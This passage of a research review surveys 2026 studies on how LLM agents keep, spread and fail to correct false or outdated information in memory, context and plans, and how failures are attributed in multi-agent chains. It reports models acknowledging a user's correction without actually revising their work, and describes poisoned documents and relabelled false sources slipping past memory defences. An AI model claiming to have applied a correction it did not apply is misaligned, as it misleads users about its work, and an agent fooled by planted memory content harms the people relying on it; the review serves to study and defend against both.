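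Consistency checks fail when a false claim fits the evidence that comes with it. A-MemGuard, a published defence for agent memory, compares a claim with its cited sources and with related memories. This check rejected none of the false claims with Qwen and Claude Opus 5, 1% with Gemma and 18% with Llama. Each false claim from the Claude agents came with a document that supported it.

The rule based on source authority worked best. It admitted a claim to memory only if the claim was fresh, came from an authoritative type of source and had nothing contradicting it. The answering agent then gave false answers 6% to 9% of the time, compared with 22% to 47% under the other rules that still answered a good share of questions. But the rule relied on how sources were labelled, and when the researchers labelled a reworded false copy as an official register document, the agent adopted it in 70% of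 cases.

Knowing exactly who copied whom would not solve the problem either. When the researchers gave one rule this information, it correctly rejected copies but still accepted a false claim in 95% of cases where a second source appeared to support the claim independently.

These filters also apply to corrections. The authority rule withholds a claim while a contradiction remains unresolved, and a customer who corrects her budget contradicts the existing record. A company that uses such a rule needs to treat her as the authority on her own budget, though not on another customer's.

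Agents can also read a false claim and write it back in new words, which makes it seem better supported. To measure this, Li and colleagues stopped the agents from reading the shared memory, but still let them write to it and accepted every claim they proposed. With Claude Opus 5, the average number of claims per run fell from 8.3 to 2.2, but the number of false writes over 60 runs fell only from 28 to 27. With Qwen, the number of false writes stayed at 33. Most of what the Claude agents wrote had depended on reading the memory, but nearly all the falsehoods came from the documents. In this experiment, correcting the false documents would have done far more than stopping the repetition. The experiment did not test whether repetition helps a falsehood past a rule that counts agreement, or what happens over longer periods, when an agent's own history can bring an error back.

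### Sharing beliefs instead of records

The same record can lead two agents to different conclusions. *Replicating Belief, Not Bits* (He and Yu, 2026) therefore proposes that agents share their conclusions along with the reasons for them. Every agent would have the same log of evidence, and the system could add entries to it but never change existing ones. Each agent would keep its own network of beliefs and record the evidence and earlier beliefs that support each one. After an important step, an agent would send its main conclusions to the others, which would check them for contradictions before accepting them.

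He and Yu illustrate the need for links between beliefs with an agent that manages computer servers. A network fault leads the agent to conclude that a database has crashed, so it shuts the database down. If operators restore the database but don't correct the agent's belief, the agent shuts it down again. With links between beliefs, the system could find the false belief and whatever the agent had derived from it. Finding these would also be the first step in a wider repair.

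Their main theorem concerns how far apart two agents' beliefs can drift. Let d₀ be the initial difference in meaning between them, and dₜ the difference after t shared updates. Suppose each update leaves at most a fraction γ of the previous difference, with γ below 1, and that misreadings and other noise add at most δ on average. Then

E[dₜ] ≤ γᵗ d₀ + δ(1 − γᵗ)/(1 − γ).

The effect of the initial difference fades, and the expected difference settles at or below δ/(1 − γ). If δ is 0.02, this bound is 0.04 when each update halves the difference (γ = 0.5) and 0.2 when each update removes a tenth of it (γ = 0.9).

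The proof is simple once one assumes that updates bring agents closer together. He and Yu acknowledge that this is a strong assumption and that language models will not generally satisfy it, since an update can push two agents further apart. They expect it to hold only under strict rules for checking beliefs and resolving contradictions. They built a prototype and simulated five agents managing 100 services, but describe the results as preliminary and not as experimental validation.

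Even if the assumption holds, the theorem covers only whether agents agree, not whether they are right. Two agents that both believe the wrong budget of 500 pounds have a difference of zero. The result also depends on how the system measures meaning. He and Yu list comparing the embeddings of the two agents' beliefs as one option, but this might place budgets of 500 and 120 pounds close together because the sentences are so similar. That would repeat the problem of corrections that look like duplicates.

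### Updating text an agent has already read

Agents also keep tool results. Liu, Fang and Qian (2026), in *When Agent Context Goes Stale*, describe an agent that maintains an online shop. It reads a file that sets the minimum order for free shipping at 100. Someone then changes the figure to 50. When the agent is asked whether an order of 60 qualifies, it says no, because its context still contains the old result. They call a tool result stale if it remains in the context but no longer matches what the agent would get by reading the same source again.

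Their system, Concord, applies invalidation to the context. It records which file, version and lines each passage came from. When a file changes, Concord looks up every passage taken from the changed lines, including passages in other agents' contexts. It replaces the passage if the change is small, or removes it and makes the agent read the file again if the change is large.

The researchers tested Concord on 40 questions whose answers were in local files. They put a false fact in a file and restored the true one as soon as the agent had read it. The table gives the number of correct final answers out of 40.

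| What the software did after the file changed | Claude Sonnet 5 | GLM 5.2 | DeepSeek V4 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 20 | 15 | 24 |
| Sent an alert that the file had changed | 26 | 23 | 31 |
| Made the agent view the old and new text side by side | 36 | 31 | 38 |
| Replaced or removed the old text (Concord) | 40 | 40 | 40 |

An alert helped mainly when it led the agent to reread the file. GLM 5.2 reread the file in 18 cases and got 17 of them right. In the other 22, it got only 6 right. Telling an agent that something has changed is therefore a weak correction unless the software also makes the agent reread the file. The side-by-side view worked better, but it used far more text than Concord with all three models.

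Concord got its perfect score in a favourable case, where the true fact returned right after the agent had read the false one, so the agent had little time to build on the error. The version tested also noticed only edits made through one tool. Concord does not revise summaries, plans or decisions that an agent has already based on the old text. In the travel assistant, a similar system could therefore update the email instance's old copy of the budget record, but not the booking agent's plan.

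### Failing to notice that a memory is out of date

In everyday conversation, people often mention new facts without correcting the earlier statements those facts make outdated. *STALE* (Chao, Bai and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a user who says he enjoys cycling to work and, months later, says he broke his leg yesterday. He never says that he has stopped cycling, but an assistant should not suggest that he cycle to work this week.

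The STALE benchmark contains 400 such cases, hidden in long conversation histories, with three kinds of question about each. In half of the cases, the new remark concerns the same fact as the old one, such as where the user lives. In the other half, it affects the old fact indirectly, as with the broken leg. The table shows averages across the two halves.

| Question | Example | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Qwen3.5-27B | CUPMEM |
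|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct | Does the user still cycle to work? | 81% | 59% | 90% |
| With an outdated assumption | Since the user cycles every day, can you plan the bike's maintenance? | 22% | 4% | 77% |
| Practical | Can you suggest a commute for this week? | 63% | 31% | 38% |

Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 55.2% overall, the best of the ordinary models. It usually identified outdated facts when asked directly, but often accepted them when a question assumed they were still true. Asking an agent "what is my budget now?" is therefore a poor test of a correction. A better test is to ask for hotels without mentioning the budget, or to ask a question that assumes the old budget. The models tested date from early 2026 or before, and later ones may do better.

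Adding a memory system did not reliably help. In LightMem, the best of the existing systems tested, a search found the new information for 77.5% of the direct questions, but ranked the old information first for 88%. When new information arrived, the system usually retrieved the related old entry, but flagged only 3.3% of these entries for updating. Both versions then stayed in memory with nothing to show which was current.

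CUPMEM, a prototype by the same researchers, makes that decision when it stores the new information. It keeps the old entry, marks it as outdated, replaces it, or records that the current value is unknown. It also looks for other entries that the change might affect. This raised the overall score of GPT-4o-mini, an older and weaker model, from 8.7% to 68.0%. But the model scored 38% on practical questions, so a well-kept memory does not guarantee that the model will act on it.

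A system can update its memory much more easily when a customer writes "my budget is 120 pounds" than when a user only mentions a broken leg. STALE is more relevant to the customer's stored preference for five-star hotels, which she never mentions but which her correction also casts doubt on.

*PACMI* (2026) points out that an outdated memory can remain true as history even though it should no longer guide decisions. Deleting every outdated memory would therefore go too far. Last year's budget, for example, may explain last year's bookings. But it also remains relevant to searches about hotels, so the system has to mark it as historical and find the other memories that depended on it.

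### Replacing a plan and keeping the useful part

Correcting a plan already under way raises a further problem, because some of the work may still be useful. *Serving a Revisable World* (Zhang, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) describes a programming agent that is changing how a piece of software communicates with other programs. The user interrupts to ask it to leave that interface alone and change only the code behind it. The old plan is now wrong, but the model's processing of the existing code is still useful.

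The usual way to handle this is to cancel the old request and send a new one. In 18 such cancellations, the researchers found that 170 tokens from the abandoned plan (the short pieces of text that models produce) still reached the recipient. Those tokens were already queued when the cancellation arrived.

Their system, RETIRE, runs on the server that operates the model and gives each plan a version number. A replacement takes five steps:

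1. The server makes the new version current and refuses any further output from the old one.
2. It stops the old version's remaining computation at the next safe point.
3. It compares the old and new contexts and identifies the opening stretch of text they share.
4. It starts the new version from the saved computation for that stretch.
5. It frees the old version's remaining memory while the new version is already running.

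In the tests, RETIRE let none of the old plan's output through. In one controlled comparison, the new plan's first token arrived 17.1% sooner with RETIRE than after an ordinary cancellation and restart. The researchers also replayed the timing of 24 real interruptions of programming agents, which came in quick bursts. Ordinary cancellation delivered 40,499 obsolete tokens, and only 3 of the 9 final versions made progress. RETIRE delivered no obsolete tokens, and all 9 made progress. Its checks slowed normal text generation by about 1%.

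RETIRE determines which computation to reuse, but it does not check whether the text behind it is true. The software that runs the agent supplies the new context. If that context still contains the 500-pound budget in its opening section, the server will correctly reuse the computation for it. RETIRE also does not cancel actions outside the server, such as a reservation request already sent to a hotel.

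### Evidence that an agent used the correction

A corrected record shows that someone changed the store, but not that a particular agent received the change or acted on it. *Beyond Corrected Memory* (Yu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a purchasing agent that learns that an approval has been revoked and must cancel the order by a deadline. To judge whether the agent complied, an investigator needs to know when it received the notice, whether it cancelled, and whether the cancellation was still in effect at the deadline. If the log does not cover the channel the agent would have used to cancel, the right verdict may be "undetermined".

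They tested how much this information matters on 398 pairs of runs. In each pair, one agent had met its obligation and the other had not. After the researchers removed one kind of evidence, such as whether an agent had received a message or which information an action relied on, the remaining records were identical in 328 pairs (82.4%), so no investigator, human or AI, could have told those runs apart. Restoring the evidence made 321 of the 328 pairs distinguishable again. The test shows which details a company needs to record. It does not show how often ordinary logs are inadequate, because the researchers chose what to remove.

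They also looked for violations in 360 existing runs and found them in 43. In 29 of these, the main problem was not old information but an assumption that the agent's evidence did not support. The runs came from three sources, one of which contained only failed tasks, so it is hard to say how common violations are in general.

The same records can help prevent mistakes. Yu and colleagues' system, CAVERT, can check an action before it takes effect. If the purchasing agent tries to place an order based on a revoked approval, CAVERT blocks the order and identifies which information the agent should read again. To do the same, the travel assistant would record which version of the budget its booking plan used and compare it with the current version just before making the reservation. The plan could then be hours old without causing a wrong booking, as long as every reservation had to pass the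 check.

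## How an agent's memory brings a corrected error back

Checking the budget record just before a booking helps only if the record is still right. Many agents rewrite their memories as they work, and a rewrite can bring back a corrected error even if neither the customer nor another agent makes a new mistake.

### Four failures that look like success

Suppose the customer writes that her budget is 120 pounds, the assistant thanks her, and its next few suggestions are cheap. The assistant could give the same replies after any of four failures, even though she would reasonably conclude that the correction worked.

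| Failure | What happens in the travel assistant | What would reveal it |
|---|---|---|
| Persistence | The record still has 500 pounds, and the cheap suggestions came from the conversation alone | Reading the memory right after the correction |
| Recurrence | The record changes to 120 pounds, and a later rewrite changes it back | Reading the memory again after each rewrite |
| Omission | A rewrite drops the budget, so the memory has neither figure | Checking that the right figure is there as well as that the wrong one is gone |
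| Mere acknowledgement | The assistant confirms the new budget but keeps the 480-pound room in its plan | Checking the plan or booking instead of the reply |

One run in the *KEEPER* experiments contains the first three. The agent worked in a text-based simulated environment and kept a short written memory, which it rewrote at every step:

pₜ = f(g, pₜ₋₁, aₜ₋₁, oₜ)

Here pₜ is the new memory, g the current subtask, pₜ₋₁ the previous memory, aₜ₋₁ the last action and oₜ the latest observation. Because the previous memory is an input to the new one, a false claim can carry over even when the latest observation contradicts it.

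At one point the memory falsely stated that the agent was in the bathroom and that a metal pot held an unknown substance. The agent then observed that it was in the kitchen and that the pot was empty. Its next memory had the right room but kept the false claim about the pot, which is persistence. The agent stayed in the kitchen, but its memory later gave the wrong room again, which is recurrence. The claim about the pot remained despite repeated observations that the pot was empty, then became vague and finally disappeared. This was omission, because the memory had never stated that the pot was empty.

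The same observation contradicted both claims, so a lack of evidence cannot explain why the agent corrected only one. The researchers picked this run after the experiment, and it does not show how common such failures are.

If a company counts only false claims, a memory that forgets everything gets a perfect score. KEEPER therefore recommends also measuring how many valid facts survive. One of its training methods made the new memory less sensitive to changes in the old one, and task scores rose. The paper did not test whether this reduced false claims, and such training could also teach an agent to ignore correct memories.

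Information can also remain in an agent's memory when deletion appears to have worked. In the *MemCut* (2026) experiments, researchers deleted the record in which a user had disclosed a fact, together with the entries derived from it. The assistants' success at answering questions about such facts fell by 12 to 50 percentage points, but 85% to 99% of the facts could still be recovered from other records. These facts were true, and true facts leave traces in many conversations. A false budget should leave fewer traces, unless the agent has acted on it and created more.

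### Acknowledging a correction without revising the work

*Clarification Is Not Correction* (Lin, Li and colleagues, 2026) stud 
ies what happens when the correction is short, recent and in plain view. In one example, a user asks for help with a memo for "tomorrow's review". The assistant assumes a board meeting and writes polished, strategic prose. The user then explains that the review is about why a software launch failed. The assistant adds causes and remedies, but the memo still reads like a board paper.

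The main experiment used 290 such tasks in writing, planning and coding. Each began with an ambiguous request, and a later message settled what the user meant. A judge model decided whether the final answer met the clarified request and scored its contamination, meaning how much of the abandoned interpretation remained. The models tested were Gemini 2.5 Pro and Flash.

The order of the messages affected the success rate even though the information was equivalent. Gemini 2.5 Pro succeeded in 50.0% of cases when the clarifying information came first and 42.8% when the ambiguous request came first. For Flash, the figures were 55.4% and 45.7%. Lin and colleagues think the models settle on an interpretation too early and then treat the clarification as an addition to it. They acknowledge that other effects of message order could contribute.

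They also compared how often the models acknowledged the clarification with how often they revised their work.

| Task | Acknowledged | Revised | Difference (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Writing | 84.0% | 94.3% | −10.3 |
| Planning | 96.4% | 93.3% | +3.1 |
| Coding | 93.5% | 86.4% | +7.1 |

The coding figures imply that the models acknowledged the clarification without revising their answer in between 7.1% and 13.6% of cases. The upper bound is the share of all coding answers without a revision. In writing tasks, the models often revised without saying so. Whether a model acknowledges a clarification is therefore poor evidence of whether it revised its answer, and the customer learns more from checking the new shortlist than from reading "Thanks, I've updated your budget".

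Coding was probably hardest because an early assumption ends up in many connected parts of a program, such as its data formats and the order of its steps. Similarly, changing the budget in the booking agent's plan does little if the plan already names a hotel, a payment and an airport transfer from that hotel.

### Why summaries helped and harmed at once

Lin and colleagues also varied how the models kept track of the conversation.

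| What the model worked from | Success | Average contamination score |
|---|---|---|
| The full conversation | 43.2% | 0.177 |
| A summary | 48.7% | 0.228 |
| A list with one current value for each item | 44.6% | 0.295 |

Summaries raised both success and contamination. This is possible because the two figures are averages over all answers, so more answers can succeed while the others retain more of the old interpretation. A summary collects the user's requirements in one place, which makes them easier to follow, but it can also state a guess as fact. For example, "The review may be a board meeting" becomes "The user is preparing for a board meeting", and a later clarification then has to override a statement that appears settled.

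In a separate check, 62.5% of summaries removed the ambiguity in this way. But only 5% contained the wrong interpretation, so lost uncertainty may be only part of the explanation. The list with one value per item had the most contamination, probably because it had no place for an open question.

In a small follow-up, Lin and colleagues told the model to discard its earlier assumptions and rebuild the answer from the clarified request. Success rose from 17.5% to 27.5%, and measured contamination fell from 0.100 to zero. Asking an agent to restart its plan may therefore work better than asking it to adjust the plan. The experiments covered two models from one family, one of which also served as the judge. They tested ambiguous requests rather than false statements, and the researchers have not yet tested agents with tools and long-term memory.

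The form in which an agent receives a correction also matters. *When Should LLM Agents Forget?* (2026) reports a case in which the software had correctly identified the current fact, but the answers still differed depending only on how the software arranged the facts in the context.

### How a deleted rule can come back

So far, something wrong was left in the memory or the conversation. An error can also return after every copy of it has gone. Wang, Panaganti and Zhou (2026), in *More Memory, Worse Agents*, call this error reproduction. It can happen if an agent records what it does and infers rules from those records. In the travel assistant it might go like this:

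1. While the budget record is wrong, the agent infers a rule: "This customer prefers five-star hotels."
2. The rule shapes a run. For a trip to Lisbon, the agent searches only five-star hotels, and the customer, who is in a hurry, books the cheapest of them.
3. The agent records the search, the shortlist and the successful booking.
4. The customer corrects her budget, and the company deletes both the old record and the rule.
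5. Before her next trip, the agent looks through past bookings to learn her tastes. It finds a five-star hotel that she accepted and infers that she prefers five-star hotels.

The rule in step 5 is new, so a search for copies of the old one would have found nothing to delete. Every statement in the record of the Lisbon trip is also true, but the record omits the reason the agent offered her only five-star hotels.

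Wang and colleagues describe the process with two stores. Before task k, the agent has a store of records

Mₖ = {(τⱼ, eⱼ, yⱼ) : j < k},

where τⱼ is an earlier task, eⱼ the sequence of actions and observations in that run, and yⱼ its outcome. A separate store Sₖ holds what the agent has inferred from such records, such as rules, summaries and skills. For a new task, the agent retrieves a limited amount of material Cₖ from both stores, and the model produces a run that depends on it:

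Cₖ = R(τₖ, Mₖ ∪ Sₖ, B) and eₖ ~ π(· | τₖ, Cₖ).

R is the retrieval procedure, B its budget and π the agent. The agent infers a new rule s from a selection of records H by a procedure φ, so that s = φ(H). An old rule can then influence a new one by this route:

old rule → eⱼ → H → new rule.

Deleting the old rule changes Sₖ but leaves Mₖ as it was, so the rest of the route remains open.

A corrected error returns on a given occasion if the agent draws on at least one record from a run in which it had seen a bad rule (probability q), then infers a bad rule (α), and then stores that rule (η). The probability of a return is therefore qαη, which is 0.06 if q = 0.3, α = 0.4 and η = 0.5. If the agent inferred rules 20 times with the same independent chances, the probability of at least one return would be 1 − 0.94²⁰, or about 71%. Wang and colleagues prove only the formula for a single occasion,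 and they stress that q, α and η change as the memory does.

A company could make q zero in the formula by keeping the agent from learning from affected records, which requires a log of which rules the agent had seen in each run. It could instead make η zero by rejecting bad rules before they are stored, which requires a way to recognise them.

### Keeping records and discarding rules

Wang and colleagues' own solution, Anti-Persistence, keeps the records but never stores a rule. For each task, the agent retrieves records of similar tasks and either uses them directly or has the model turn them into temporary advice. The advice may be a pattern to copy, a broader strategy or a list of mistakes to avoid. The software chooses among these options by how well each has worked on similar tasks, with a small penalty for extra calls to the model. After the task, the software deletes the advice and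 stores the run and its outcome.

The researchers compared this with other designs on simulated household tasks (ALFWorld), online shopping (WebShop) and elementary science tasks (ScienceWorld), using three models. Each agent trained for ten rounds of 50 tasks and was then tested on tasks outside the training set. The averages below cover all nine combinations of model and benchmark.

| What the agent kept | Average success |
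|---|---|
| Records, with temporary advice (Anti-Persistence) | 59.9% |
| Records only | 53.5% |
| Rules only | 49.0% |
| Records and rules | 49.3% |

Anti-Persistence had the highest success rate in seven of the nine combinations. Both exceptions involved Gemma-4-31B. On the household tasks, Reflexion, an older method in which the agent writes comments on its own attempts, scored 98.0% and Anti-Persistence scored 97.3%. On the science tasks, keeping both records and rules scored 56.3% and Anti-Persistence scored 54.1%. Results for Anti-Persistence on those science tasks varied by about six points between repetitions, so neither loss is clear. Its narrowest win, 46.3% to 45.3% with Llama-4-Scout on the shopping tasks, is also unclear.

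In a more direct test, agents produced advice in both conditions, and the only difference was whether they stored it. Discarding it was better in all four combinations tested. With Llama-4-Scout, agents succeeded on 54.7% of household tasks when they discarded their advice and 26.7% when they stored it. With Qwen3-Coder-Next, a stronger model on these tasks, the rates were 96.0% and 92.7%.

Anti-Persistence only prevents an agent from retrieving an old rule and following it again. Temporary advice still shapes the run, and the agent keeps the record of the run. In the Lisbon example, the assistant would have no stored rule about five-star hotels, but it could infer one from that record each time it plans a trip.

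### The evidence for error reproduction

Stored rules might do harm simply because agents apply them to the wrong tasks, so better results without them do not prove that errors pass from old rules to new ones. To test for this, Wang and colleagues traced which rules an agent had seen during the runs that led to each new rule. They flagged a rule if agents that retrieved it succeeded at least five percentage points less often than agents that did not. In most of six combinations of model and benchmark, rules with a flagged ancestor were more likely to be flagged themselves, by up to 55 percentage points.

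This is an association, and task difficulty could explain it without any inherited error. If an agent retrieves certain rules mainly for difficult tasks, those rules will look harmful. Rules inferred from the same tasks will tend to be retrieved for similar tasks, so they will look harmful too. The researchers do not report how many rules were in each group, which makes the size of the difference hard to interpret.

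Two controlled studies test parts of the mechanism. In the first, GPT-5.5 wrote matching pairs of correct and incorrect rules for 30 tasks in AppWorld, a benchmark that simulates everyday apps. Qwen3-Coder-Next succeeded in 23% of tasks without rules, 40% with the correct rules and 20% with the incorrect ones. The content of a rule therefore affects the agent's performance, which is the first step in the mechanism. But the incorrect rules lowered success by about one task in 30, much less than the correct rules raised it.

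In the second study, which used the shopping tasks, GPT-5.5 screened new rules before the agent stored them. Screening raised success from 38.7% to 46.0% for an agent that kept only rules. But adding the screened rules to Anti-Persistence lowered its success from 56.0% to 44.0%. Even rules that pass screening can make an agent worse if it already has good records to work from.

Neither study tracked whether an error led an agent to form a new rule. To test this directly, researchers would plant a false rule in an agent's memory, let the agent work with it for a while, delete it, and count how often the agent infers it again. As a control, a second agent would learn from records of the same tasks done without the false rule. Until someone runs such a test, error reproduction is a plausible mechanism with supporting evidence, but no one knows how often it happens.

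### Two paths back into the conversation

In *When Errors Become Memories*, Xiao, Wang and colleagues (2026) did intervene directly, though on a simpler system, a chatbot that has no stored rules and updates its memory after each exchange. A false statement by the chatbot can affect later answers in two ways. The chatbot may store the statement (the memory-update path), or the statement may influence what the user asks next (the question-feedback path). For example, if the chatbot recommends three luxury hotels and the user asks which of them has a pool, her question keeps the conversation on luxury hotels even if the memory is correct.

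The researchers wrote 144 conversations of 15 turns, with another model playing the user. At turn 3, the chatbot gave either a correct answer or one that differed only in one false claim. They ran four versions of each conversation, in which the error could enter through the memory, the user's next question, both or neither.

Let Y be the rate at which the error appears later. Its first subscript shows whether the memory received the correct answer (c) or the erroneous one (e), and its second shows the same for the user's next question. The effects are:

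- Total effect: Yₑₑ − Y꜀꜀
- Memory-update effect: Yₑ꜀ − Y꜀꜀
- Question-feedback effect: Y꜀ₑ − Y꜀꜀
- Interaction: the total effect minus the other two

Suppose the error appears in 60% of later answers when it enters through memory alone, 30% through the question alone, 70% through both and none otherwise. The interaction is 70 − 60 − 30 = −20 percentage points. A negative value means that the paths overlap, because either one alone would have made some of the same answers wrong. Xiao and colleagues found that interactions were mostly negative or close to zero.

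The error's effect on ordinary answers faded quickly. With Qwen2.5-7B it fell from 58 percentage points one turn after the error to 4 points after twelve turns, and with OLMo3-7B from 64 to 7. The error lasted longer in the memory, and direct questions could still elicit it after it had disappeared from ordinary answers. The memory-update path accounted for most of this persistence. So if an error stops appearing after a correction, the reason may only be that the conversation has moved to another subject.

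To test repairs, the researchers let the error spread for a few turns and then restored the memory, the conversation or both to a clean state. The table gives the average remaining effect, measured with direct questions. A value of 0.178 means the error appeared 17.8 percentage points more often than in the clean conversation.

| What the researchers restored | Remaining effect | Reduction |
|---|---|---|
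| Nothing | 0.178 | – |
| The conversation | 0.129 | 27.5% |
| The memory | 0.053 | 70.2% |
| Both | 0.003 | 98.3% |

Restoring the memory removed most of the effect, but nearly a third remained while the old conversation was still in the context. A company that cleans the memory of a customer's agent should therefore also start a new conversation or remove the affected passages from the old one.

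The near-perfect result for restoring both is the best a company could expect, because the researchers knew exactly when the error had entered and what a clean state looked like. A company would need a copy saved before the error entered, or a way to find and repair everything derived from the error. The repair test also used one small model and a simulated user, which may be less likely than a real customer to notice the error and object.

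### Memory usually helps

Memory can still help agents complete tasks. *How Much Should an Agent Remember?* (Jayaram, Isahagian and colleagues, 2026) reports on a system that IBM uses in its own products. An agent writes short lessons after each task, and the software merges near-duplicates into guidelines, the kind of rule that Anti-Persistence discards. On AppWorld, DeepSeek-V3.2 completed 79.8% of tasks without memory and 89.3% with all 191 of its guidelines. The weaker gpt-oss-120b rose from 39.9% to 51.2% with all its guidelines, and to 55.4% with about 29 selected for the task. GLM-5 stayed at 87.5%, and no model got worse with its full set.

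Memory can also protect a correction. In *Remember When It Matters* (2026), a separate memory agent helped most when the working agent was about to ignore a specific fact or rule and the memory agent reminded it. In one airline case, the reminder stopped the agent from changing a ticket against the rules. In the customer's case, a reminder of the 120-pound limit just before the booking would stop the agent from exceeding it.

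IBM's results seem to conflict with those of Wang and colleagues, but the systems worked differently. IBM's agents derived their guidelines from a fixed set of training runs, and the benchmark runs did not change those guidelines. Wang and colleagues' agents went through ten rounds, in which stored rules could influence the runs that produced the next rules. The models and tasks also differed, so this feedback may not fully explain the apparent conflict.

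*Useful Memories Become Faulty When Continuously Updated by LLMs* (2026) provides better evidence that repeated updating is the problem. Zhang, Lin and colleagues took 19 visual puzzles that GPT-5.4 could solve without memory and had it write lessons from the correct solutions. When it wrote the lessons in a single pass, it still solved all the puzzles. When it updated the lessons after each puzzle, over several rounds, it failed on 46% of the puzzles it had solved before.

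Newer models showed a similar rise and fall when a coding agent managed its own memory over 400 steps of such puzzles.

| Model | No memory | Best score with memory | After 400 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 78% | 80% | 68% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 40% | 58% | 48% |
| GLM 5.2 | 22% | 44% | 22% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 28% | 40% | 18% |

Memory helped every model at first. By the end, only Claude Sonnet 5 still did better with memory than without it. A company that tested memory early in an agent's use could therefore approve a system that later does harm.

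### What is safe to keep

Zhang and colleagues also changed what GPT-5.4 could do to its lessons during an update, while giving it the same puzzles in the same order.

| How the agent updated its memory | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| It could rewrite old lessons | 43.2% |
| It could only add lessons, with the old ones in view | 50.0% |
| It could add and delete lessons but not rewrite them | 64.0% |
| It could only add lessons, without seeing the old ones | 70.0% |
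| It kept the original records and wrote no lessons | 76.6% |

Hiding the old lessons raised accuracy by 20 points in the two conditions where the agent could only add lessons. This is controlled evidence that old lessons can make new ones worse. However, the agent read the old lessons directly here, whereas in error reproduction they act through recorded runs. For a company, the table suggests that an agent should infer new rules from the original records without seeing the old rules, and should not edit rules in place.

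Original records did best here and in most of Wang and colleagues' comparisons, but they can also preserve errors. Zhang and colleagues deliberately used records of solved problems or correct solutions, so their experiments provide little evidence about records that contain an error. Xiao and colleagues compared a memory that the chatbot continually rewrites with one that keeps every exchange as a separate entry. The error gradually faded from the rewritten memory but stayed in the other for as long as they measured. Rewriting gradually removes facts as well as errors, and an archive that keeps both needs some way to mark what a person has corrected.

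*MoM* (2026) proposes keeping an outdated value and linking it to the one that replaced it. In its example, an agent changes a client's budget from $30,000 to $50,000 after reading that the client has raised it. A week later, the user says that the increase was a mistake. The agent can't restore the old figure if it overwrote it, and if it kept both as ordinary entries, it may retrieve either. With the link, it can restore $30,000 and explain why it briefly used $50,000. For the Lisbon trip, a similar note would record that the agent had chosen the hotels under a false budget, so the booking is no evidence of the customer's taste.

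Rules are harder to judge, because a rule can be false even when many runs support it. One of IBM's most frequently derived guidelines told the agent to keep requesting pages of results until a page had fewer items than the page limit. The agent assumed a limit of 20, but the default was 5, so it mistook the first page for the last and missed everything after it. Several runs had led to the same guideline, and the system counted them as support. An engineer had to rewrite it by hand. Jayaram and colleagues now say they would not let such a memory run unattended without some signal of whether its contents are correct or recent.

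Their system also lost information needed for later corrections. An early version of the merging step rebuilt each guideline's description from a fixed list of fields and silently dropped everything else about its origin, including how many lessons supported it. If the travel company's software did the same, the company could attach a note to the Lisbon booking but couldn't tell which rules the agent had drawn from that booking.

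## Finding where in a chain of agents to intervene

Before a company can mark a booking as the result of a false budget, someone has to work out that the budget caused it. The customer sees only the last step, a confirmation for a room at 480 pounds, and would naturally tell the booking agent that it has made a mistake. But the booking agent reserved the hotel at the top of its shortlist, as instructed. The planner had put the wrong budget into the plan several steps earlier, and it may do so again if the customer corrects only the booking agent.

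Failure attribution means identifying the agent and the step responsible for a failed run. An ordinary program often stops with an error message where something goes wrong, but an agent can fail silently (*Towards Risk-free AI Agent Deployment*, 2026), and an early bad decision may show its effects only many steps later. *Error-Propagation Modeling for Failure Attribution in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (Liao, Zhai and colleagues, 2026) therefore distinguishes the source of an error from the steps that carry it forward and the symptom that reveals it. In the customer's run, the planner is the source, the searcher carries the error, and the booking agent shows the symptom.

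### Two definitions that can disagree

Suppose the company has added a reviewer to the travel assistant to check each plan before the booking agent acts on it. The run then has five steps.

| Step | Agent | What it does | Can the run still succeed afterwards? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Planner | Settles the dates | Yes |
| 2 | Planner | Copies the 500-pound budget from memory into the plan | Yes, if a later agent notices |
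| 3 | Searcher | Lists hotels at 400 to 500 pounds | Yes, if a later agent notices |
| 4 | Reviewer | Approves the plan without noticing the wrong budget | Yes, if the booking agent asks the customer |
| 5 | Booking agent | Makes a non-refundable booking | No |

Most research looks for the earliest fix, meaning the earliest step whose correction would have turned failure into success. Let Z be 1 for a failed run and 0 for a successful one, and let r⁽ⁱ⁾ be the run that would have followed if the agent had acted correctly at step i. The responsible step is then

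i* = min{i : Z(r⁽ⁱ⁾) = 0}.

Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Seeing the Whole Elephant*, look instead for the point of no return, the earliest step after which every possible continuation fails. If C(t) is the set of all ways the run could continue after step t, the responsible step is

t* = min{t : Z(c) = 1 for every c in C(t)}.

In the example, the earliest fix is step 2, though better decisions at steps 3, 4 or 5 would also have saved the customer's money. The point of no return is step 5, because until then the booking agent could still have asked her about the price.

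Chen and colleagues' instructions for labelling real runs can even lead to step 4, because they assign responsibility to an agent whose job is to catch errors, here the reviewer, if it misses one that was still recoverable. *DCFA* (2026) mentions two benchmarks with different goals. One is for finding mistakes that set off a cascade of further ones, and the other is for finding every error in a run.

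A company needs to know whether an attribution tool identifies the earliest fix, which helps the company decide which agent to improve, or the point of no return, which shows how long a person has to step in before the damage is permanent.

Neither definition leads to the lasting fix. The planner correctly copied the budget from memory, where an earlier session had written it, and the trace covers only this run's steps. If an engineer corrects the plan at step 2, this trip will go well, but the planner will read 500 pounds from memory again before the next one.

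Inherited errors of this kind can be common. In ChainSWE, a test in which programming agents fix several bugs in the same software one after another, agents fixed 58.9% of bugs when they started from a correct version and 36.5% when they inherited the results of earlier fixes. *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual* (Pakhomov and Nijkamp, 2026) attributes 48% of the later failures to the inherited software. In many of these cases, an investigator who read only the trace of the failed fix would be looking in the wrong place for the cause.

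### Who&When, the first benchmark

Research on automatic attribution started with Who&When, a 2025 benchmark of 184 failed runs on tasks that require web research and other tools. A hand-built team of agents called Magentic-One produced 58 of the runs, and teams that a program assembled for each task produced the other 126. For each run, experts labelled the agent responsible for the failure and the earliest step where a correction would have prevented it.

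The study tried three ways of having a language model find them:

- All at once: the model reads the whole trace and names an agent and a step.
- Step by step: the model reads one more step at a time and stops when it thinks it has found the mistake.
- Binary search: the model decides which half of the trace contains the mistake, then which half of that half, until one step is left.

The table shows how these methods and a newer one performed on Who&When. The results come from Liao and colleagues, who combined published figures with their own tests. None of the methods had access to the right answer to the task.

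| Method | Agent, hand-built team | Step, hand-built team | Agent, assembled teams | Step, assembled teams |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random guess | 12.0% | 4.2% | 29.1% | 19.1% |
| All at once | 48.3% | 5.2% | 59.5% | 15.9% |
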